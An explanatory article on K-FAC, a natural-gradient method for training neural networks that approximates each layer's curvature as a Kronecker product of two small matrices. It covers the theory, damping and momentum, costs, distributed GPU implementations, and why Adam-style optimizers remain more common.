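# K-FAC: natural-gradient training with Kronecker-factored curvature

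## How K-FAC approximates a layer's curvature

K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) is a method for training neural networks that Martens and Grosse introduced in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015). Training adjusts a network's parameters, mostly the weights connecting one layer of units to the next, to reduce a loss function that measures the network's errors. Most training methods use only the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss along each parameter. K-FAC also estimates the curvature, which is how those slopes change as the parameters change. For a large layer, the matrix holding this information would be too big to work with, so K-FAC approximates it with the Kronecker product of two small matrices. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) lists uses for the same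 approximation outside training, including model pruning, uncertainty estimation and tracing a model's behaviour to its training data.

### Curvature and the natural gradient

Gradient descent moves each parameter a small distance against its gradient, which is usually estimated from a random batch of training examples. Momentum adds a decaying sum of earlier steps, so parameters move faster while their gradients keep the same sign. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, which gives each parameter its own step size.

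The two-parameter loss ½(100x² + y²) shows the difficulty these methods face. The slope along x grows a hundred times as fast as the slope along y. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent removes the error in x in one step, but y shrinks by only 1% per step and needs about 460 steps to fall a hundredfold. With a rate above 0.02, x diverges. Separate step sizes for x and y solve this because the valley in the loss lies along the y axis. If the valley instead runs at 45 degrees to the axes, x and y have to move together, and separate step sizes no longer help.

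A curvature matrix deals with both cases. A second-order method replaces the loss h near the current parameters θ with a quadratic,

h(θ + δ) ≈ h(θ) + ∇hᵀδ + ½ δᵀBδ,

where δ is the step, ∇h the gradient and B the curvature matrix. The quadratic has its lowest point at δ = −B⁻¹∇h. Multiplying by B⁻¹ lengthens the step in directions of low curvature and shortens it in directions of high curvature, whether or not those directions line up with single parameters. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, treats gradient descent as the special case where B is a single number times the identity matrix. To be safe, that number must match the highest curvature in any direction, so progress is slow in all the others. The gain from a fuller matrix can be large. Martens and Grosse put the usual cost of minimizing a network's loss at about 100 updates for Hessian-free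 optimization, an earlier method that uses the full curvature, against 10,000 to 100,000 for methods that use only its diagonal. Each Hessian-free update, however, can take hundreds of inner iterations, each about as expensive as a gradient.

The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) can serve as B in place of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A neural network's Hessian can be negative in some directions, and the quadratic has no lowest point along them. The Hessian is the sum of two terms. The first is the average of JᵀH_L J, where J holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters and H_L is the second derivative of the loss with respect to those outputs. The second contains the network's own second derivatives, weighted by how far the outputs are from fitting the data. The GGN keeps only the first term, which is never negative in any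 direction if the loss is convex in the outputs. The second term vanishes as the network comes to fit every training example.

In networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, the GGN and the Hessian agree within each layer, and those are the parts that K-FAC keeps. The two matrices can differ across layers, so Martens's statement that they coincide wherever the Hessian exists is too strong. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) gives the counterexample w₂·ReLU(w₁x), whose mixed derivative in w₁ and w₂ is not zero.

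The Fisher information matrix, F, has a different origin. The ordinary gradient gives the steepest direction if distance means straight-line distance between parameter settings, which is an arbitrary choice: rescaling a parameter changes the answer. Amari (1998), in *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning*, argued that in a parameter space with structure of its own the steepest direction is the natural gradient, F⁻¹∇h. Here the measure of distance is how much the model's predictions change. For a small step δ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predictive distributions, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is about ½ δᵀFδ. The Fisher itself is

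F = E[∇log p(y|x,θ) ∇log p(y|x,θ)ᵀ],

an average over training inputs x and over outputs y drawn from the model's own predictions.

For the most common losses, the Fisher and the GGN are the same matrix. Martens shows that the Fisher also has the form JᵀMJ, where M is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution alone. M equals H_L whenever the second derivative of the log-probability does not depend on the label y. This is true for squared error, and for cross-entropy if we count the final softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities) as part of the loss. In those cases a natural-gradient step is also a second-order step, and the usual safeguards for second-order methods apply. The most important is damping, which adds a positive amount to the curvature before inversion.

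The *empirical* Fisher also averages outer products of gradients, but it computes the gradients using the training labels instead of outputs drawn from the model. It adds little computation, because training needs those gradients anyway. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) points out that, because of this use of the training labels, it is not a sampling estimate of the Fisher. When a model can fit all its training examples, the individual gradients and the empirical Fisher go to zero, while the true Fisher approaches the Hessian.

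Martens gives a one-parameter example in which the empirical Fisher produces steps of the wrong size. For the loss ½θ², the curvature and the Fisher are both 1 everywhere, but the empirical Fisher is θ². At θ = 0.1 the gradient is 0.1, and dividing it by the Fisher gives a step of 0.1, which lands on the minimum. Dividing by the empirical Fisher gives a step of 10, which is a hundred times too long. At θ = 10 the empirical Fisher gives a step of 0.1, which is a hundred times too short. On a small housing-price regression, Kunstner and colleagues found that the empirical Fisher step could point almost opposite to the natural gradient.

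Adam's average of squared gradients estimates the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. Adam's square root prevents runaway steps but also takes it further from the natural gradient, and Kunstner and colleagues suggest that methods like Adam may succeed by adapting to gradient noise instead of curvature. The original K-FAC uses the true Fisher, which it estimates by drawing labels from the model's predictions and running one extra backward pass with them. Some later reimplementations use the empirical Fisher instead, so software called K-FAC may approximate either matrix.

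### From one huge matrix to two small ones

A fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. Its block of the Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, which take more than a petabyte at four bytes each. The work of inverting a matrix also grows with the cube of its width. K-FAC's two factors for the same layer are each 4,096 by 4,096, so together they have 33.6 million entries and take about 134 megabytes.

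A layer with weights W maps its input vector a to outputs s = Wa, before the nonlinearity. An extra input fixed at 1 takes care of the bias. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to s, backpropagation gives the weight gradient for a single example as g aᵀ, so the entry for the weight from input j to output i is gᵢaⱼ. K-FAC's saving starts from the fact that just two vectors, a and g, determine a single example's gradient over all 16.8 million weights.

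Stacking the columns of g aᵀ into one long vector gives a ⊗ g, where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of the first array by the whole of the second. The outer product of this vector with itself is aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ, and the exact Fisher block for the layer is its average, E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ]. K-FAC then takes the two averages separately:

E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ] = A ⊗ G.

The factor A measures how large the layer's inputs are and how they vary together, and G measures the same for the gradients at the layer's outputs.

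Martens and Grosse apply the same replacement to the blocks that link one layer to another, but they knew of no efficient general way to invert the resulting matrix. The standard form of K-FAC therefore drops the linking blocks and treats each layer alone. In their example network, the matrix without these blocks was a rather poor approximation of the matrix with them. However, a training step uses the inverse, and the inverse of the full matrix was close to block-diagonal. They explain this using linear regression. Each row of an inverse covariance matrix holds, up to scale, the coefficients for predicting one variable from all the others. The most useful gradients for predicting one weight's gradient are those of other weights in the same layer, followed by those in the layers directly above and below. Martens and Grosse also derived a block-tridiagonal version that keeps the links between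 adjacent layers in the inverse. It was significantly more accurate but required more complicated algebra.

With the layers separated, inversion is easy, because (A ⊗ G)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ G⁻¹. Nobody has to form the large product. For a gradient V, laid out as a matrix of the same shape as W, the preconditioned gradient is

U = G⁻¹ V A⁻¹.

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and write matrices row by row. Let A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], so the inputs tend to rise and fall together, and let G = [[1, 0], [0, 0.25]], so the loss is less sensitive to the second output. Let the gradient be V = [[3, 0], [0, 3]]. Then A⁻¹ = ⅓[[2, −1], [−1, 2]], G⁻¹ = [[1, 0], [0, 4]], and

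U = [[2, −1], [−4, 8]].

The second row, which holds the weights into the second output, is four times the size of the first because the curvature there is a quarter as large. The off-diagonal entries come from the correlation between the inputs. The first row of V is (3, 0), which is 1.5 × (1, 1) plus 1.5 × (1, −1). The inputs vary three times as strongly along (1, 1), where they move together, as along (1, −1), where they move in opposite directions. K-FAC therefore divides the (1, 1) part by three and leaves the (1, −1) part unchanged, which gives (2, −1). A method that used only the diagonal of A ⊗ G would produce [[1.5, 0], [0, 6]] and leave the other two weights unchanged.

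Heskes (2000), in *On "Natural" Learning and Pruning in Multilayered Perceptrons*, derived much the same layer-by-layer approximation fifteen years before K-FAC. He interpreted the matrix as measuring a step by the squared change it causes in each layer's outputs s, weighted by G, which roughly converts a change in s into a change in the model's predictions. Heskes computed G exactly, which takes a lot of computation for networks with many outputs, and set the damping by hand. Martens and Grosse estimate G by sampling and adjust the damping during training, a difference they regard as crucial to K-FAC's performance.

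### The independence assumption

Replacing E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] with A ⊗ G is exact if a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. In a real network they generally are not, because the inputs help determine the predictions and therefore the gradients. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), a survey of optimizers, stresses that K-FAC requires only the weaker condition that products of two inputs are independent of products of two gradients. In fact, the replacement is exact as long as those products are uncorrelated.

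K-FAC's approximation can be badly wrong. Consider a layer with one weight, where a and g are numbers. The true curvature is the average of a²g², which K-FAC approximates as E[a²]E[g²]. Suppose a and g both have size 2 in half the cases and are both 0 in the rest, with g positive and negative equally often. The true curvature is half of 16, or 8, but K-FAC gives 2 × 2 = 4, so the undamped step would be twice as long as it should be. Suppose instead that each is nonzero half the time, but one has size 2 exactly when the other is 0. The true curvature is then 0, but E[a²] and E[g²] are still 2, so K-FAC still gives 4. The correlation between a and g is zero in both cases, so checking it would not reveal either error.

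Hong and colleagues describe how this limitation affects larger layers. K-FAC cannot represent a weight that is rarely active and rarely receives a large gradient, or an input pattern that produces high activity and large errors at the same time. Along each of its directions, K-FAC sets the curvature to the product of one eigenvalue of A and one of G, which generally differs from the true curvature along that direction. A later variant, EK-FAC, re-estimates these values.

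Martens and Grosse worked out the error exactly. For inputs a₁ and a₂ and gradients g₁ and g₂ it is

κ(a₁, a₂, g₁, g₂) + E[a₁] κ(a₂, g₁, g₂) + E[a₂] κ(a₁, g₁, g₂),

where κ is a cumulant, a quantity that captures interaction among several variables beyond what smaller groups of them explain. In the one-weight layer the four-way cumulant is zero and each of the other two terms is 2 in the first case and −2 in the second, which accounts for the errors of 4 and −4. Cumulants of three or more variables vanish for jointly Gaussian variables, so K-FAC would be accurate if inputs and gradients were close to Gaussian. The formula relies on the gradients averaging to zero, which they do for labels drawn from the model but need not do for training labels.

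Martens and Grosse knew of no argument that real networks should be close to Gaussian, so they measured the approximation's error in one network. It had layers of 256, 20, 20, 20, 20 and 10 units and classified shrunken images of handwritten digits, and they stopped its training at an error rate of 5%. Over all pairs of weights in the middle four layers, the approximation's total error was 2894.4, compared with an upper bound of 4134.6 calculated from the cumulants without allowing for terms that cancel. The cumulants therefore predicted the size of the error fairly well, but these totals are sums of raw errors, so they don't show how large the error is relative to the Fisher. For that, Martens and Grosse relied on a visual comparison, in which A ⊗ G reproduced the coarse structure of the exact matrix. One small, partly trained network is weak evidence for a general claim, and they called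 the approximation a major one that probably would not become exact under any realistic assumptions, even in a limiting case.

Later work showed that the Kronecker approximation is exact for deep linear networks with Gaussian outputs. These networks stack several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, which is unrealistic. Bae, Zhang and Grosse (2018), in *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient*, cite a proof by Bernacchia and colleagues from the same year. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) extends the result to a version of K-FAC for layers that reuse their weights, again with Gaussian outputs. In a deep linear network, g is a random output error, drawn from the model's Gaussian, that fixed matrices carry back to the layer. The input doesn't affect g, so a and g are independent. For nonlinear networks, *Efficient Bilevel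 Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) cites a result by Karakida and Osawa that K-FAC converges as fast as the exact natural gradient in the limit of infinitely wide layers, in a regime where the network behaves almost linearly in its parameters. This doesn't show that K-FAC's matrix is accurate, because a method can train quickly with an inaccurate one.

### Whitening and invariance

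K-FAC can also be justified without assuming independence. Whitening a signal transforms it so that its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *The Natural Gradient by Analogy to Signal Whitening* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2012) uses whitening to explain the natural gradient in general, and for K-FAC the analogy is exact. If we replace the layer's inputs a with a′ = A^(−1/2)a and rescale its outputs so that their gradients g become g′ = G^(−1/2)g, the second-moment matrices of a′ and g′ are both the identity. In these coordinates the ordinary gradient is G^(−1/2) V A^(−1/2). Translating a step along it back to the original weights multiplies it by G^(−1/2) and A^(−1/2) again, which gives G⁻¹VA⁻¹. Martens and Grosse prove a fuller version, in which a K-FAC step without damping is the same as a plain gradient-descent step in a network whose activities and gradients are both centred on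 zero and whitened.

K-FAC is unaffected by many choices that affect ordinary training. Suppose one network takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and another takes values from 0 to 255, with first-layer weights 255 times smaller to compensate. The two networks compute the same function. Under gradient descent with equal learning rates, however, the second network's first-layer step changes the outputs 65,025 times as much, because the gradient and the inputs are both 255 times larger. Under K-FAC, the factor A is 65,025 times larger for the second network, which cancels the difference exactly. The same holds for any invertible affine change (a linear map plus a shift) to a layer's inputs or outputs, including the change that turns logistic units into tanh units. This invariance assumes matching starting points and negligible damping.

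*A Coordinate-Free Construction of Scalable Natural Gradient* (Luk and Grosse, 2018) explains why K-FAC works by defining it without reference to any coordinate system. Under this definition, K-FAC is the exact natural gradient for a slightly different measure of distance between networks, so it need not be considered an approximation. The usual natural-gradient step is invariant to any smooth change of parameters, but only to first order, so the invariance weakens as steps get longer. K-FAC is invariant only to affine changes to each layer's inputs and outputs, but this holds for steps of any length. Diagonal methods lack this invariance, and even shifting the inputs by a constant is enough to change the path they take.

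## Computing a training step and spreading it over many processors

The formula U = G⁻¹VA⁻¹ gives an update direction for each layer, but an optimizer also has to estimate A and G from small batches, choose how far to move, and avoid inverting large matrices at every step. The algorithm that Martens and Grosse published in 2015 does all three. Later multiprocessor systems kept its preconditioner but replaced much of the rest of the algorithm.

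### Estimating and inverting the factors

As in ordinary training, each step starts with a forward pass that computes the network's predictions for a batch of examples, and a backward pass with the training labels that gives the gradient. K-FAC then takes an eighth of the batch, draws labels for it from the model's own predictions, and runs a second backward pass with those labels. The layer inputs from the forward pass go into A, and the gradients from the second backward pass go into G. One sampled label per example was enough for a good estimate.

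Using the empirical Fisher instead avoids the second pass, and its faults seem to matter less on large image classifiers than expected from theory. Osawa, Tsuji and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable and Practical Natural Gradient for Large-Scale Deep Learning*, trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. They saw no difference between the two matrices in convergence or final accuracy, so they dropped the second pass.

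A single batch is too little data for the factors. If the batch has fewer examples than the layer has inputs, A has zero curvature in some directions and no inverse. K-FAC therefore keeps running averages,

A ← εA + (1 − ε)A_batch, with ε = min(1 − 1/k, 0.95) at step k,

and does the same for G. For the first 20 steps this is a plain average of all batches so far. After that, the weight of an old batch falls by 5% per step, because factors computed at parameter values that the network has long since left would mislead it. Hessian-free optimization has no equivalent, since the exact Fisher has no compact summary to average, and it must estimate curvature from one batch at a time.

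K-FAC updates the averages at every step but recomputes their inverses only at each of the first three steps and every 20 steps. Martens and Grosse found that this reduced the quality of the steps only slightly, because curvature changes slowly. But Osawa and colleagues report that the factors fluctuate rapidly early in ImageNet training, and that refreshing them only once in 20 steps during this period seriously harms convergence. They instead compare each new matrix with its previous two versions. If it differs from the last one by 10% or more, they halve the interval until the next refresh. If it is close to both, they set the new interval to the sum of the last two intervals.

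### Damping, rescaling and momentum

Inverting a curvature of 0.001 multiplies the gradient by 1,000, even if the 0.001 is mostly estimation error. The usual remedy adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue, which gives A ⊗ G + λI. That is a sum of two Kronecker products, so inverting the factors separately no longer works. K-FAC splits the damping between the factors instead:

(A + π√λ I) ⊗ (G + (1/π)√λ I), where π = √(average eigenvalue of A / average eigenvalue of G).

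The average eigenvalue of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal divided by its width. With π = 1, both factors would receive the same amount, which could outweigh a small G and hardly affect a large A. The formula raises each factor by the same fraction of its average eigenvalue. In the two-by-two example above, the averages are 2 for A and 0.625 for G, so π is about 1.79. If λ is 0.01, A receives 0.179 and G receives 0.056, each about 9% of the factor's average.

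Multiplying out the split version gives A ⊗ G + λI plus two extra terms. Martens and Grosse derived π by minimizing a bound on the size of these terms, but they are not negligible. In the example, the split raises the lowest curvature from 0.25 to 0.36, whereas exact damping would raise it to 0.26. Even so, Martens and Grosse found that the split often worked better than exact damping, for reasons they called somewhat mysterious.

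Damping alone did not give good steps. Because A ⊗ G is itself inaccurate, λ had to stay large, and a large λ hides the directions of low curvature, where a second-order method has the most to gain. K-FAC therefore treats the damped result, Δ, as a proposal and sets its length with the exact Fisher. Let q(δ) be the quadratic approximation of the loss introduced earlier, with F + λI as its curvature matrix. Along Δ, q is lowest at δ = αΔ, with

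α = −∇hᵀΔ / (ΔᵀFΔ + λ‖Δ‖²).

This needs only the number ΔᵀFΔ, which depends on how the network's outputs change along Δ, so K-FAC never has to form F. In the earlier one-weight layer, whose true curvature is 8 but whose K-FAC curvature is 4, the undamped proposal lands as far past the minimum as the weight started before it, so the loss does not fall. Rescaling gives α = ½, which lands on the minimum. Martens and Grosse saw the same failure in a real network. After 500 steps of training, the unscaled proposal gave no improvement unless the damping was very strong. In a layer with many weights, though, α corrects only the proposal's length, not its direction.

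The best λ changes during training, so K-FAC adjusts it every five steps using the Levenberg-Marquardt rule, which divides the actual change in the loss by the change that q predicted. If the ratio is above 3/4, the model is reliable and K-FAC multiplies λ by 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. If the ratio is below 1/4, K-FAC divides λ by the same number. The loss falls much less than predicted, or rises, when λ is too small, while too large a λ gives accurate predictions but needlessly short steps. The experiments started from λ = 150. A poor starting value can slow training considerably, because λ needs about 90 steps to fall a hundredfold at this rate.

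The full algorithm also replaces √λ in the two factors with a separate constant, γ, because λ guards against errors in q as a model of the loss, while γ guards against errors in A ⊗ G as a model of the Fisher. Every 20 steps, K-FAC tries the current γ, a value about 40% lower and one about 67% higher, and keeps whichever gives the lowest q.

K-FAC uses the same quadratic model to set momentum. The final step is δ = αΔ + μδ₀, where δ₀ is the previous step. K-FAC chooses α and μ together to minimize q by solving two linear equations, so nobody has to set a momentum constant by hand. Over many steps this finds a better minimum of q than any single proposal, which makes up for some of the error in A ⊗ G. On a noiseless quadratic loss, the procedure is identical to conjugate gradients, the inner solver of Hessian-free optimization, with K-FAC as the preconditioner. Noisy gradients weaken the effect,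 so momentum helps most early in training or with large batches.

### What a step costs

For a network with ℓ layers of width d and a batch of m examples, Martens and Grosse estimate the arithmetic in an average step of the block-diagonal version, with their settings, as

(3.425C₁ + 1.25C₂)ℓd²m + 0.055C₃ℓd³ + 1.1C₅ℓd² min(d, m).

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) costs (2C₁ + C₂)ℓd²m. The constants depend on the implementation: C₁ is for passes through the network, C₂ for forming gradients and factors, C₃ for inversion and C₅ for multiplying by the inverses. The paper gives no values for them, but it notes that inverting a matrix takes at least several times as long as multiplying two of the same size. With C₁ = C₂ = C₅ = 1 and C₃ = 20 as illustrative values, the costs in units of ℓd³ are:

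| Part of the step | m = d | m = d/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, gradient, factors and exact-Fisher products | 4.68 | 0.47 |
| Inversion, averaged over 20 steps | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Multiplying the gradient by the inverses | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| K-FAC in total | 6.88 | 1.68 |
| SGD | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| K-FAC relative to SGD | 2.3 times | 5.6 times |

Inversion's share of the computation rises from 16% with the larger batch to 66% with the smaller one, because the computation needed for inversion depends only on the layer's width, while the rest shrinks with the batch. Inverting at every step would raise the two ratios to about 9 and 75.

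Multiplying by the inverses takes less computation only because a batch gradient is the product of two thin matrices, one d-by-m and one m-by-d, and K-FAC can multiply each by an inverse before combining them. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, prevents this because it adds a term that does not split the same way. The formula also counts operations as if they ran one after another. Inversion is hard to parallelize, so it is slower on a GPU than the count suggests, and Martens and Grosse often found it faster on a CPU.

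### The autoencoder experiments

The 2015 tests used three deep autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct an input after passing it through a narrow layer. The inputs were images of handwritten digits, curves and faces, and all the tests ran on one computer with one GPU. The baseline was SGD with Nesterov momentum, with settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the same problems. Martens and Grosse left out methods with a diagonal curvature matrix, including Adam-style ones, because in their experience these did worse than the baseline. They reported error on the training set because they were studying speed, not how well the networks handle new data.

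On all three problems, K-FAC with momentum made orders of magnitude more progress per step than the baseline, and much more per second. Without momentum, K-FAC was not significantly faster than the baseline. K-FAC with momentum also used batches that grew from 1,000 examples to the whole training set by step 500, while the baseline used fixed batches of 250 or 500, and K-FAC without momentum also used a fixed size. Larger batches therefore account for some of the advantage per step, and perhaps for some of the apparent effect of momentum.

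A separate test on the digits varied the batch size. K-FAC's progress per step grew faster than the batch size with momentum and roughly in proportion to it without momentum, while the baseline gained far less. This suggested that K-FAC would make better use of many processors than SGD, because it could exploit large batches and would need fewer steps, so the processors would synchronize fewer times.

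The block-tridiagonal version, which keeps links between adjacent layers, made 25% to 40% more progress per step than the block-diagonal version. Its matrix decompositions take more computation, though, so it made only moderately more progress per second. Martens and Grosse judged the block-diagonal version probably better overall, and the later distributed systems use it.

### Dividing the work among processors

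In ordinary data-parallel training, every GPU holds a copy of the network and processes its own share of the batch. The GPUs then average their gradients so all copies take the same step. In K-FAC, each GPU can also compute A and G from its own examples, but the GPUs must average these matrices before inverting them. The inversions for different layers are independent, so different GPUs can do them at the same time.

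Ba, Grosse and Martens (2017), in *Distributed Second-Order Optimization using Kronecker-Factored Approximations*, gave these jobs to separate machines. Most GPUs computed gradients and sent them to a central server that held the parameters. In the ImageNet experiments, one additional GPU computed A and G on its own batches. CPUs inverted the factors in the background while training continued with older inverses. A step then took only 5% to 10% longer than an SGD step with the same batch size. On a small image classifier, inverting in the background made steps about 1.5 times as fast without noticeably reducing the progress per step.

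AlexNet, an older image classifier, was harder because one of its layers has 9,216 inputs, from 256 channels at 36 image positions. Ba and colleagues therefore split that layer's A again, into a 36-wide and a 256-wide matrix. The inverses were still often hundreds of steps old, but K-FAC trained AlexNet 1.5 times as fast as SGD with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's inputs using statistics from the batch. On GoogLeNet, another classifier, K-FAC was 3.5 times as fast as standard SGD with batch normalization, but only 1.5 to 2 times as fast after Ba and colleagues improved that baseline.

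These speedups come from a single server with eight GPUs that simulated a larger system. Osawa and colleagues point out that the SGD baseline for ResNet-50 reached only around 70% accuracy, well below what good SGD training achieves, so the results do not show that the method trains a competitive model faster.

*Large-Scale Distributed Second-Order Optimization Using Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2018) addressed the accuracy problem by using K-FAC to train ResNet-50 to about 75% accuracy in 35 epochs, or passes through the training set, with batches of up to 16,384 images. SGD usually takes 90 epochs. With batches of 131,072, K-FAC needed only 978 steps, but these amounted to about 100 epochs, so it no longer used less data than SGD. The researchers simulated that batch size by adding up results over several smaller batches.

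The 2020 follow-up by Osawa and colleagues has no central server, which would have become a bottleneck. Each GPU computes A on its own images during the forward pass. It sends each layer's A to the GPU responsible for that layer while the backward pass runs, then sends the gradients and G. The responsible GPU adds up what it receives, inverts the factors, updates the layer's weights and sends them to all the other GPUs. Adding GPUs reduces the inversion work per GPU until there are about as many GPUs as layers, of which ResNet-50 has 107 by their count. The work of building A and G is not divided this way, because every GPU has to do it for all layers on its own images.

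With 1,024 GPUs and batches of 32,768, this system reached 75.4% accuracy in 5.5 minutes and 45 epochs. The same paper lists an earlier SGD run that reached 75.1% in 1.2 minutes on 2,048 GPUs of the same type. That run needed about twice as many epochs, but it used larger batches and each step took 0.05 seconds, compared with 0.19 for K-FAC. Needing fewer epochs therefore did not make K-FAC the fastest option. The runs also differed in software and number of GPUs, so they do not isolate the optimizer's effect.

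Pauloski, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Network Training with Distributed K-FAC*, compared training times directly by running both methods on the same cluster, with a stricter target of 75.9%. They assigned individual factors to GPUs in rotation, so a layer's A and G could go to different GPUs. Each GPU computed the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of its factors and sent them to all the others. Every GPU could then precondition gradients by itself, so the steps between refreshes needed no more communication than SGD.

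Eigenvalues also make exact damping easy, because λ can be added to each product of an eigenvalue of A and one of G. On a small image task with batches of 1,024, this version reached 92.9%, compared with 91.7% for K-FAC with explicit inverses. The explicit inverses here used the same constant in both factors, without π or the square root, so this result does not contradict the 2015 preference for split damping.

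Pauloski and colleagues projected that K-FAC would train ResNet-50 to the target accuracy in 18% to 25% less time than SGD on 16 to 256 GPUs. They calculated these times from the average length of an epoch, using 55 epochs for K-FAC and 90 for SGD. The gain depended on infrequent refreshes. On 64 GPUs, SGD took 178 minutes, while K-FAC took 152 minutes with a refresh every 100 steps and 128 with one every 500. With a refresh every 1,000 steps, K-FAC took 124 minutes but missed the target accuracy.

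The advantage shrank for larger networks. For ResNet-152 it was 5% to 8% on up to 128 GPUs, and on 256 GPUs K-FAC was 11% slower than SGD. Computing the factors took about six times as long as for ResNet-50, and adding GPUs did not reduce that time. The GPUs also had unequal shares of the decomposition work, because some factors are far larger than others. Going from 16 to 64 GPUs sped up the fastest GPU's share by a factor of 6 to 8 but the slowest GPU's by less than 2, and the others had to wait for the slowest.

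Communication between processors also takes time. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights, but its factors have 76.9 million distinct entries, so averaging the factors moves three times as much data as averaging the gradients. The largest factors belong to convolutional layers, which apply one small filter across an image. For a three-by-three filter over 512 channels, A has 4,608 rows and columns. In *Accelerating Distributed K-FAC with Smart Parallelism of Computing and Communication Tasks*, Shi, Zhang and Li (2021) measured the effect of dividing the inversions among 64 GPUs. This cut inversion time from 292 to 51 milliseconds per step, but sending the results to every GPU added about 134 milliseconds. For one network, DenseNet-201, dividing the inversions made training slower overall.

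Shi and colleagues therefore had every GPU invert the small matrices itself and divided among the GPUs only those that take longer to invert than to send. They also sent each layer's factors while the GPUs were computing the next layer's, and combined small messages to reduce start-up delays. Steps were 13% to 19% faster than when the GPUs divided all the inversions, and 10% to 35% faster than when they divided none. The arithmetic is the same, so training needs the same number of steps. *Scalable K-FAC Training for Deep Neural Networks with Distributed Preconditioning* (2022) likewise found that once GPUs share the inversions, computing and sending the factors become the bottleneck.

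These systems test K-FAC's preconditioner more than the complete 2015 algorithm. Ba and colleagues fixed momentum at 0.9, tuned damping by hand, and limited each step by an estimate of how much it would change the predictions. They used A ⊗ G for that estimate because products with the exact Fisher at every step were too slow. Pauloski and colleagues set a constant damping of 0.001 and used an ordinary learning-rate schedule. Recent descriptions are similar. *Towards Guided Descent* uses fixed damping, and *Compression Trinity* (2026), which presents a later variant called MKOR, gives K-FAC's update with running averages and a plain learning rate. The 2015 paper described its method as virtually free of tuning, but that does not apply to versions without the automatic controls.

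For a language-model layer of width n that processes b sequences of R tokens each, *Scalable Thermodynamic Second-order Optimization* (2025) gives K-FAC's computation as proportional to bRn² for building the factors plus n³ for inverting them. With a million tokens per batch and a width of 4,096, the first term is about 240 times the second, although inversion is harder to parallelize. Combining the tokens of each sequence before building the factors reduces the first term to bn(n + R) with similar results. The same paper proposes special-purpose hardware to accelerate K-FAC, but running averages complicate the design because they require the hardware to have A and G in explicit form. *Towards Guided Descent* still describes both the computation and the engineering as significant challenges for models with billions of parameters.

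## Why Adam-style methods stayed standard, and what has begun to replace them

K-FAC is worth using when the steps it saves would take more time than the work it adds. For most large networks, developers have judged that it isn't worth using, and have chosen Adam or AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient scaling. The main alternatives to Adam are now Shampoo, SOAP and Muon, which also precondition whole weight matrices, as K-FAC does, but need only the gradient. K-FAC is still used mainly in scientific computing, where networks are small and answers must be precise.

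### What K-FAC adds to training

Adam stores two running averages per weight, or 33.6 million numbers for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. For the same layer, K-FAC with momentum stores the factors A and G, their inverses and one momentum value per weight, or 83.9 million numbers. The gap is wider for layers that are far from square. With 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, Adam needs 134 million numbers and K-FAC needs 638 million, because G alone has 268 million entries. Dividing the factors among GPUs reduces the memory each GPU needs but adds communication.

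K-FAC also takes longer per step, but it can reduce the number of steps enough to make up for this. In *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*, Eschenhagen and colleagues trained an image classifier and a network for graph data to fixed accuracy targets. K-FAC needed 50% to 75% as many steps as a first-order reference run, and total training time fell by a similar proportion. Both networks were much smaller than current language models.

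K-FAC also has more settings to choose when it lacks the automatic controls of the 2015 version. A typical implementation needs a learning rate, momentum, a damping value, an averaging rate for the factors and a refresh interval. The version in *On the Parameterization of Second-Order Optimization Effective Towards the Infinite Width* (2023) has separate damping for A and G, and an exponent for the inverse that need not be 1. The paper also derives how the learning rate and damping should change with a network's width, so that developers can tune them on a narrow network and reuse them on a wide one.

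The engineering obstacle is harder to overcome. An Adam-style optimizer needs only the gradient from backpropagation, however each layer computed it. K-FAC also needs every layer's inputs a and output gradients g, so its code has to collect them during the forward and backward passes. Training software for large models often discards a layer's inputs to save memory, or splits one layer across several GPUs, and K-FAC has to work around both.

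K-FAC also needs a new formula for each kind of layer that reuses its weights. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every image position t, so one example's gradient is a sum, Σₜ gₜaₜᵀ. The outer product of this sum with itself includes a term for every pair of positions. In a 2016 paper on convolutional layers, Grosse and Martens removed the terms for pairs of different positions by assuming that gradients at different positions are uncorrelated and that all positions have the same statistics. A and G then come from summing or averaging aₜaₜᵀ and gₜgₜᵀ over positions.

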